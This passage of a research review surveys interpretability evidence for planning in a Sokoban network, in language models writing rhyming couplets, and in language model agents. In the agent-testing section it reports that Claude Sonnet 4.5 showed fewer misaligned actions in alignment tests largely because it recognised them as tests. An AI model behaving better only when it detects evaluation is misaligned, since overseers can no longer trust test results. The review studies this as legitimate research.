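In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, most of the same group then traced the computation through the network's weights. Each layer has 32 grids of activations, called channels, for a total of 96. In many of them, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will move in the channel's direction. Some channels encode moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others encode moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. Using separate channels for nearer and later moves lets the network plan to push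 boxes across the same square twice, in different directions.

Kernels, which are small grids of weights, carry activation from each square to its neighbours. The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. The network chose between them as follows:

1. In the first rounds, the beginnings of both routes appear. On the box's square, the channels for "down" and "right" are about equally active.
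2. Kernels extend the routes forwards from the box and backwards from the target, one square at a time. Other kernels add the turns.
3. The routes stop growing when they reach the target or an obstacle.
4. Meanwhile, the two channels suppress each other on the box's square. The kernels slightly favour "down", which wins by the end of the network's second step.
5. Channels for the player copy the winning route, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand above the box to push it down. The network takes its next move from these channels.

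A simplified calculation shows how a slight advantage can settle the choice. Suppose "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.50. In each round, each value is multiplied by 1.5 and reduced by half of the other's previous value, with a minimum of zero.

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.125 |

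The gap doubles each round, and "right" reaches zero in the fifth. If we take away the suppression, both values grow. Similarly, when the researchers removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels in the real network, both routes stayed active.

They also tested how much ordinary play depends on these channels. They replaced a group of channels' stored activations with ones from a single step of computation, and measured how many medium-difficulty levels the network still solved. Success fell by 57.6% when they replaced the activations of the 59 channels involved in planning, but by only 10.5% for the other 37. Replacing a random 37 of the planning channels still reduced success by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the planning group being larger.

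The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more separately trained copies of the network. Their explanation also helped them fix a weakness. On boards much larger than those in training, the planned routes faded before they could join up. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 squares across. After they multiplied the weights that maintain its activations by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 squares across.

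### Does the network search?

The network generates competing routes and chooses one, so whether it searches depends mainly on whether it evaluates where they lead.

The network doesn't seem to store and compare route lengths. In the prepared level where it chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7, the researchers had filled in both routes until each was two squares short of the target, and the longer one reached the target with higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, it tends to choose shorter routes because they join up sooner.

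However, a procedure can search without comparing lengths. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, extends every route one step at a time and stops when a route reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route only because shorter routes reach the goal first. A similar process might explain why the network's thinking time didn't match the work A* did. A* examines positions one after another, while this network extends many routes at once, so the time it needs should depend more on the length of the route than on the number of positions.

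A better test is to change where a route seems to lead and see whether the network still chooses it. The researchers came close to this in a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, then turned and hit a wall. The wall produced negative activations, which spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction. Another route then replaced it and connected to the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

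The network stopped rejecting the route when the sign of failure was gone, so the failure was why it had rejected the route. The researchers repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels. It preserved the neighbouring part of the route 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-term ones. This larger test covered only the neighbouring square, so the evidence that a dead end changes the final choice of route comes mainly from one level.

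I count this as a limited form of comparing alternatives by predicted outcome. The network represents competing routes for a box, encodes how each push would move it, and drops routes that hit a wall. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level, or the total reward they would earn. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the player by a single square changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In two examples, the network also ignored a newly opened shorter route, which suggests that it can settle for a route that works.

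Some descriptions of the network go beyond this evidence. The forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box* already called it a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by optimisation. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the same label but say only that they can identify "sort of a value function". The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a learned model of how moves change the board, which is closer to what the experiments show.

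An earlier maze network shows that such a label can be uninformative. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls that network "technically a learned optimizer". The mazes had only one route between any two points, so the network could find the way by eliminating dead ends and never had to choose between working routes.

### Why this network was easier to understand

DRC(3,3) has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Its goal is also visible on the board, as boxes and targets, so the researchers knew where a plan should begin and end. Because the activations line up with the board's squares, the researchers could read or edit the plan for one square without first finding where the network stored it.

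The researchers could also build a level with exactly two routes, or move a wall and watch the plan change. But they explained only part of this network, and other designs may work differently. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, which has no memory between moves, but nobody has traced its computation in the same detail.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI research agents could repeat Bush and colleagues' work. They gave a group of agents the trained network and the research question, but no web access and none of the findings. They divided the original results into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. The agents did best at probing and worse at changing the plans or explaining how the plans form. They didn't discover that the network plans from both ends.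 Some of the models may have seen the 2025 paper in training, so the score could overstate how much the agents worked out for themselves.

Other AI systems that Du and Chung tested recovered at most about a fifth of the findings on average. These systems chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which held back the rest of their work. Bush and colleagues could use the layout of the game to choose what to probe for. That choice is harder with a language model, because its activations don't line up with a board and its goal may not appear in its input.

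## Worked case: language models that write rhyming couplets

Rhyming couplets, like Sokoban boards, let researchers know what a plan would have to contain and roughly where to look for it. The last word of the first line determines which sounds the second line can end in, several words before the model writes that ending. Researchers can change the required rhyme by changing a single word, then use a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the second line fits the new rhyme.

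A model could rhyme well without planning by writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and picking a rhyming word only when it needs one. Researchers call this improvisation. A model that plans would also choose the earlier words to lead to the rhyme, so the most useful evidence is in the middle of the line.

### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

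To find out how it got there, they built a more readable stand-in for the model, called a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that reproduces part of the model's computation using features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. Theirs had 30 million features. They then traced which features led to which others:

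1. The end of "grab it" activates features for the sound of the rhyme.
2. At the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line, these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features promote other features that make Haiku write the word.

Because the stand-in only approximates Haiku, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests this account by changing the features in Haiku itself. It suppresses the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injects a feature for "green" found in another poem. This intervention was tried at each token in turn, and it changed the final word only when applied at the line break.

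The plan also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku could write "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line has no comparison, as we would expect, because "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal and not to a habit. This supports the first three claims about planning: Haiku encodes the coming word, the encoding helps to produce it, and the encoding shapes the steps in between. Haiku had two candidates active at once, but nobody has shown that it compared how the two lines would turn out.

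Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injection overrode the rhyme, and "verdant" leads naturally to "green". Other lines fit less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the sample successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

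"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for a planned word in only about half the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always make one. The paper also says that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the examples it presents are successes. The study is therefore strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

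### Where other models keep the rhyme

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Haiku, because the company doesn't release the model's weights. Other researchers have studied open models instead, often with simpler tools than a transcoder.

Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear". Patching at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, patching the last word redirected the rhyme in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30 of 62, about where patching the line break started to work. At its peak, patching the line break redirected 63% of lines, though the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break and use the copy from then on.

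In each of 13 other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, patching the line break in every layer at once redirected at most 7% of lines. Patching the last word in the same way redirected 75% of lines in Llama-3.1-70B, so this model still depends on the word itself.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another, for example from words like "sick" to words like "pain". They averaged the model's activations over 85 first lines for each rhyme and calculated

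steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They then added this vector at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

The two groups agree about Gemma-3-27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2. Size can't be the only factor, since a model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and one with 70 billion doesn't. Gemma models also treat the line break as a separate token, whereas Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it. But that can't be the full explanation, since the smaller Gemma-3 models don't use the line break either.

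Claims that still smaller models plan their rhymes have not held up. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B had a planning site like Haiku's, then corrected the paper in July. Steering had changed the rhyme when applied at the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyming word, but not when applied at the line break.

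A skeptic could object that those prompts left the model only one word to write. Jacopin (2026) addressed this in a later study, *Planning or Improvisation?*, by letting Gemma-2-2B write a whole line after steering it towards "around" at the line break. The model put "around" first in 703 of 720 lines. One of these, "Around the town, she went about", still ends in the rhyme that the poem originally required, so steering had changed the next word but not the rhyme.

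This experiment shows how scoring can make an intervention look successful when it isn't. The number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 with steering, but some of those lines merely repeated the injected word, "around". When Jacopin left out lines that used "around" before the end, 20 lines had the new rhyme without steering and 4 had it with steering.

Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma-2-2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Unlike steering, this test doesn't depend on finding the right features, so it is better evidence that the model doesn't encode the rhyme at the line break.

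### Does looking back count as a plan?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found a causally active planning site at the line break in one of 14 models. This disagreement is mostly about whether the rhyme's presence at the last word of the first line counts as a plan.

Suppose a model starts the second line without having chosen a rhyme. When it reaches the end, it looks back at "brick", the last word of the first line, and writes "trick". If we steer the activations at "brick" towards the sound of "pain", the model will find that sound when it looks back and write something like "rain". A model that planned its rhyme would also switch to the new sound, so changing the rhyme this way is very weak evidence of planning.

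Hanna and Ameisen traced a process much like this in Qwen-3 models. One model completed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, from which it copied features for the sound of "stayed". These sound features eventually led the model to produce "laid".

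The information in the first line is about a word already written, much as the maze network's record of the cheese was about the present maze. It becomes a plan only if the model uses it to represent what it will write later and that representation guides what it writes now.

Looking back at the first line doesn't rule out planning, either. Halfway through the second line, a model could look back, settle on "rain", and write "sun and" to prepare for it. It would have planned the last three words without storing anything at the line break. Patching the line break can therefore show where a model stores its rhyme, but a model that fails that test may still plan. To find out whether it does, we have to check whether the rhyme affects the words before it.

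### Do the earlier words lead to the rhyme?

To test this, Maar and colleagues took the second line of a couplet a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the line before it, and had the same model write a new ending. The prompt no longer contained the word the line had to rhyme with. If the model had originally generated the earlier words to lead to the rhyme, it should still have produced that rhyme more often than chance.

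All 23 models did. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to theirs. This is much better evidence of planning than a change in the final word, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would not be expected to write earlier words that lead to it.

However, the subject of the poem could produce some of the same effect. A first line ending in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line may mention stars and lead to the rhyme "light" even if the model planned nothing. The steering vectors are averages over many such lines, so they could encode the subject as well as the sound.

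Hanna and Ameisen ran a more demanding test on five Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of each first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

The researchers next compared the new second line with the original. They removed the last word from each and had the model complete both lines while still steering it. If the model had written the new line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the new line than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, although the results for the larger models slightly favored planning.

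Keeping the steering on may have hidden some preparation. In some couplets steering may produce the new rhyme after almost any line, and in others it may fail even after a suitable line. The two lines would then score the same even if one prepared for the rhyme better. So this negative result is evidence against strong preparation, but the test could have missed a weaker kind.

The models also differ in what they represent in advance. Haiku had features for particular words, while the Qwen-3 features mostly stood for pieces of sound, such as the vowel and final consonant of "stayed". A sound alone gives a model little to build towards, because "laid", "shade" and "parade" share that sound but need different words before them. In a small minority of couplets, though, the largest Qwen-3 model did have a feature for a particular word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the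 night". When Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer models that were continuing children's stories, the models often wrote the feature's word. Only a few of the outputs also stayed coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase, though larger models were better at this. Any plans these models make may be only a few words long.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning by two tests. An active feature must encode a later word, and subtracting that feature must change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text.

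They gave Gemma-2-2B the couplet about the carrot, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. Some features responded to sounds like the end of "grab it", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word. This looks like improvisation, and it fits what Jacopin later found in the same model. But one couplet is weak evidence of how Gemma-2-2B writes poetry in general.

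### Shorter plans in grammar and code

The choice between "a" and "an" is an easier test of the same ability, because a model has to plan only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

Another test used arithmetic problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", since one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The results were weaker for a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la".

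Maar and colleagues got a more positive result from questions with paired answers, such as "an eye" and "a heart". At the question mark, they steered each model from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models, this changed the answers and shifted the balance between "a" and "an" towards the article that fits the second noun.

The two groups' results differ partly because they counted differently. Suppose steering raises a model's use of "an" from 5% to 20%. Maar and colleagues would count this as evidence of planning because the model became more likely to use the article that fits the new noun. The model would still fail the grammar test because "a" remains its most likely choice.

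The shift could also have another explanation. A steering vector contains everything that differs on average between two sets of questions. If a model has already encoded "an" at the question mark, the vector could change the article directly rather than through the noun. Hanna and Ameisen have stronger evidence on this point because they intervened on features for the noun itself.

Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned and sometimes improvised when writing code, even within one program. They used 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1", and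 produced a program that failed its test. The comma makes sense only if more instructions follow, so this is a plausible case of a short plan.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to write a program to calculate tetrahedral numbers, and it used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for "2" made it write a different, incorrect program. But they traced that feature back to the first layer at the word "find" in the description of the task. A model has done very little processing by then, so it can hardly have chosen a formula. Suppressing the feature may simply have disrupted how it read the task.

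The two tests can't easily distinguish these cases. Subtracting a feature has to change the text, but the new text doesn't have to fit a different plan, so an intervention that only damages the model could also pass. Nainani and colleagues exclude nonsensical outputs to guard against this. They also label a case "can't say" if the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to the earlier copy. These precautions would not catch an intervention that makes the model write a readable but worse program.

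### One couplet under five definitions

The five main studies changed different things in different places and required different effects:

| Study | Position changed | Intervention | Effect required | Models | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Each token in turn | Suppress features for the planned word and inject another | The last word changes, and so do the words leading to it | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Plans, at least in some poems |
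| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier token | Subtract features for a later word | The next word and one in between change, and the later word disappears | Gemma-2-2B | Improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word of the first line, or the line break | Add the average difference between two rhymes | The rhyme changes, and the line leads to it more often than chance | 23 models, up to 32 billion parameters | All plan |
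| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | Suppress features for one rhyme and boost another | The rhyme changes, and the new line makes it likelier than the old line did | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion | Larger ones plan forward, with little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break, separately | Replace activations with those from another couplet | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | 14 models, up to 70 billion | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site there |

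Maar and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and it continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered the model at the line break towards words that rhyme with "pain", it preferred "sun and rain" after "enduring".

In the middle of the line, the unsteered model was about 13 times as likely to write "every" as "sun". Under steering, "sun" was about 240 times as likely as "every". When the steering was removed but two attention heads were given the outputs they had produced under it, "sun" was still about 100 times as likely as "every". These heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break, and they usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of the second line.

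Nobody has applied the other four tests to this couplet, but we can work out roughly what we would conclude from each if its intervention had the same effect as the steering.

Under Ma and Rui's definition, Gemma-2-9B has an active planning site at the line break, because changing the activations there changed the rhyme. They score only the last word, so the line "enduring every strain" would also have passed. Lindsey and colleagues would also want the words before the rhyme to change, and here those words did change. However, their account of Haiku involves a particular planned word, and this steering specified only a rhyme.

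The steered line would probably do better on Maar and colleagues' regeneration test. Without the first line, "And stood for years, enduring sun and" leads easily to "rain", but the original's "enduring every" could lead to "storm" at least as naturally as to "trick".

The result under Hanna and Ameisen's definition is harder to predict. Suppose that, with steering on, the model produces the new rhyme 90% of the time after "enduring sun and" and 85% after "enduring every", perhaps by writing "every strain". The difference is small, so the test would find little backward planning. With steering off and the first line removed, the figures might be 80% and 5%, and the test would find much more backward planning in the same line.

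Finally, the couplet would fail Nainani and colleagues' definition. The words up to "enduring" stay the same, so the first word to change is "every", and the planned word, "trick", comes immediately after it. Their second test requires a change in at least one word between those two, so the couplet would fail however strongly the plan affects "every".

These are mostly disagreements about what to call planning. A change in the last word alone, or the position where the model stores the rhyme, isn't enough to show that the model builds its line towards a rhyme. The words before the rhyme should also change in a way that makes the new rhyme more likely. A plan that covers only two or three words can still reasonably count, as long as we say how short it is.

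### What remains in dispute

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition, such as whether Qwen-3 shapes its lines to fit the rhymes that end them. Maar and colleagues found that it does so more than expected by chance, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it. Both tested Qwen-3 models, so a difference in models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear whether larger models work like Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The descriptions of activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions can contain false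 details, so the researchers tested them with an intervention.

They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". Then they turned both versions into activations and steered Opus with the difference. The steering succeeded about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

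This supports the claim that Opus encodes an upcoming word at the line break and that the encoding affects what it writes. It is weak evidence that Opus prepares for the word, because "like a" fits before "mouse" as well as "rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activations at the line break instead of adding to them, Haiku consistently switched to "mouse", but Opus kept its original rhyme. Opus may therefore spread its plan over more tokens or use it at a different layer.

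Another weakness is that Opus may have seen the couplet during training, since Lindsey and colleagues published it in March 2025. A model that had memorized the line would also represent "rabbit" early. Replications on newer models should use new couplets.

One experiment could address both disputes by combining the better parts of the earlier ones. It would start with hundreds of pairs of first lines like those of Ma and Rui, in which the last words mean nearly the same but don't rhyme, such as "fright" and "fear". This keeps the subject almost constant while changing the rhyme. The model would write a second line for each. The researchers would then remove the first line and the last word, as in the regeneration test, and measure

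gain = P(rhymes with "fear" | line written for "fear") − P(rhymes with "fear" | line written for "fright")

If the model improvises, the rhyme affects only the last word, so one shortened line should be no more likely than the other to lead to "near" or "appear", and the average gain should be close to zero. If it plans, the gain should be positive. Researchers could then remove the last two words, the last three and so on, and let the model write the rest. The point where the gain disappears would show how far ahead the model plans.

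This part of the experiment needs no access to activations, so outsiders could run it on the largest commercial models. In open models, they could then patch the activations at the line break while the model writes its line, remove the patch, and measure the gain again. If the line written under the patch makes the new rhyme more likely, the model keeps a plan at the line break and builds the line from it. If only changes to the last word of the first line have that effect, the model plans by looking back at that word.

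## Testing language model agents: which animal criteria transfer

A language model agent is a language model that takes many actions with tools to complete a task. It might read files, run commands and edit a program until the program works. The plans researchers have found in couplets cover a few words, but an agent can work for hours, and a step in the first minute may become useful only at the end. The agent also writes as it works, so it could keep a plan in its text, in its activations or in both.

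An agent that finishes a long task may have planned it or just taken one familiar step after another. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity with ravens and rats, and some of their criteria carry over to agents better than others.

| Criterion in animal research | With a language model agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for a need not felt now | No clear counterpart | An agent has no appetite to satisfy |
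| Saving a tool for use elsewhere | Works with changes | The agent's text can carry the later problem along |
| A task new to the individual | Hard to establish | Nobody knows everything the model has read |
| Success on the first trial | Easy to obtain | Copies are not separate individuals, and may recognise a test |
| Outcome devaluation | Works as a change of payoff in mid-task | The agent may have a learned rule for such changes |
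| Recording and changing internal activity | Far easier, given the weights | Outsiders lack the weights of the strongest agents |

### Needs and tools for later

Researchers who test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis first feed an animal until its present appetite can't explain what it does next. An agent has an instruction instead of an appetite, so this step has no equivalent. A tester could ask the agent to tidy a folder, mention that tomorrow's job will need one of the files, and check whether it keeps that file. But the mention of tomorrow's job is part of the current prompt, so the agent could pass by following a rule such as "keep whatever the user says will be needed".

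The spoon test is easier to adapt. Suppose an agent finds a fault in a payment program but can't repair it yet. It is allowed to carry 3 of 20 files into a second session, which starts with no other record of the first. The fresh start matters because a transcript of the first session would show the agent the problem again.

Lind's objection to the raven study applies here too. Some files, such as the one that explains how to run the program, help with almost any job, so an agent that always took those would often do well. The crow experiment suggests using several faults that each need different files, so that no fixed preference works for all of them.

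### Novelty

Experimenters could count how often their ravens had exchanged a token before the test, but nobody can count how often a language model has met similar problems. Its training text may include planning puzzles, their solutions and articles about the tests themselves. A tester who generates a problem at random can be nearly sure that the model has never seen that exact problem, but can't show that it has never seen a similar one.

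Comparing two conditions reduces this problem. A model trained on many accounts of how to speed up a program will be more likely to use the usual methods in both conditions, so familiarity with those methods can't explain why it abandons one in only one condition. The tester still has to consider the narrower possibility that the training data described similar changes of circumstance.

### First trials by the thousand

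The raven study had eight first trials, but a tester can save the state of an agent and its environment just before a choice and run the agent from that point a thousand times. Each run is a first trial, because the weights stay fixed and nothing passes from one run to the next. The tester can also question one copy without affecting the others.

A thousand runs on one problem still tell us mostly about that problem. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The uncertainty in its average score is then

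standard error = √(0.09 / number of tasks + 0.16 / number of runs)

With 5 tasks and 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Spreading the same 500 runs over 100 tasks reduces it to about 3.5. Even then, the result applies to only one model, much as testing one raven thoroughly would tell us little about other ravens.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. An agent that recognises a planning test might likewise write a careful plan that it would skip in ordinary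 work. Testers should therefore make the task look like ordinary work and, where they can, check the activations for signs that the model recognises the test.

### How fully does an agent use its abilities?

Several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness, the tendency to act towards a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest judging a policy by whether it is near-optimal for many simple reward functions. An agent that used good shortcuts without planning could also score well, so this measure can't tell us whether an agent plans. It also doesn't separate an agent's effort from its ability.

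Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability by measuring how well a model does compared with how well it could do. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so it needed several to get a good estimate. To find out how accurately the model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that well.

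Two blocks picked at random add up to 15 cm on average. With five blocks to choose from, the two tallest add up to 17.5 cm on average. Suppose a model's towers would average 17.3 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can, but they actually average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.78.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three other tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without measuring again. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

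In another task, models had to work out an arrangement of blocks and then build it, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored very high on goal-directedness, because they built about as well as when building was their only task.

An agent with a fixed habit of measuring every block ten times and stacking the two tallest would score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence of planning. A low score isn't evidence against planning, because developers may have trained the models to finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and a model that weighs time against accuracy could reasonably stop measuring early. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and had to leave out models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the environment's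 replies. Researchers testing for planning can still use the method of measuring component skills separately. If an agent can't estimate a block's height even when that is its only task, its failure to build the tallest tower is weak evidence about whether it plans.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a devaluation experiment. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through small mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze given to it as text. In some mazes it had to collect a key and open a door to reach the goal, and it succeeded in all 100 runs.

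The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those took it towards the key. The 75% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random wrong move would also often bring the agent closer to the key.

In a third set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would do so about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

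Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. If so, the key attracted the agent because of value it gained in training, as the stone does the raven in Lind's model. But the test isn't quite devaluation, because the key was never useful during those runs. A tester could get closer by starting with a locked door and opening it after the agent has set out for the key. An agent that was fetching the key to open the door should then turn towards the goal.

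### Reading the agent's next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Each probe had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't build a sensible route from its own earlier guesses. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

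Random guessing is too weak a rival here, because routes tend to go straight. Suppose that each move repeats the one before it 65% of the time. A probe that could read only the first move, and predicted the same move ten times, would get the following results:

| Moves that must all be right | Best probe before reasoning | Repeating the first move (65% assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 41.5% |
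| 5 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The 65% figure is hypothetical, and the true figure would depend on the mazes. But the example shows that the probe could succeed even if the network encodes only one direction rather than a route. A better test would score only the moves where the route turns.

The probes also recovered a rough map. Even in the largest mazes, their estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were within two squares of the truth on average. The map helps explain failures, since an agent with a wrong map could plan well and still make wrong moves. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the recovered map. Some of these would have been right by chance, because an open maze often has more than one right move.

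Activation patching changed the agent's choices only when it replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or at the last token before the move. Replacing them all at the description is much like giving the model a different maze, and replacing them at the last token could change the move without changing any plan. So we have weak evidence that this agent encodes its later moves and no good evidence that such an encoding guides its choices.

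### Is the comparison fair?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned that researchers can hold animals to a standard that people don't meet, a mistake he called anthropofabulation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, summarise it as defining psychological terms by the human case and exaggerating human abilities. Someone who says an agent plans only if it compares every option before acting makes this mistake. A person who walks home by the only route she knows has a plan but would fail that test.

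Millière and Rathkopf describe a bias in research on language models toward assuming that a model lacks an ability if it fails a test of that ability. In one study they cite, people understood sentences nested inside other sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

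Other failures happen because the model has too little computation, as when it has to answer without writing anything first, or because two processes in the same network interfere with each other. Interference is a plausible explanation for the forgotten chess puzzles, where Leela found the winning move and then played a safer one. An agent might also plan well but fail because it misread a file or misused a tool.

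This argument could excuse any failure unless the tester has to show that the supposed obstacle affects performance. Testers should apply Millière and Rathkopf's condition that an extra demand must make performance worse and be separate from the ability in question. A tester who blames a clumsy tool should therefore replace it and see whether the agent improves.

The other bias they describe is dismissing a method because people don't use it. The Sokoban network extends many routes at once, from the boxes and from the targets. A person probably doesn't solve the puzzle this way, but that is no reason to deny that the network plans. By their standard, a method must be general and flexible, and a table of memorised answers would fail whether a person or a machine used it.

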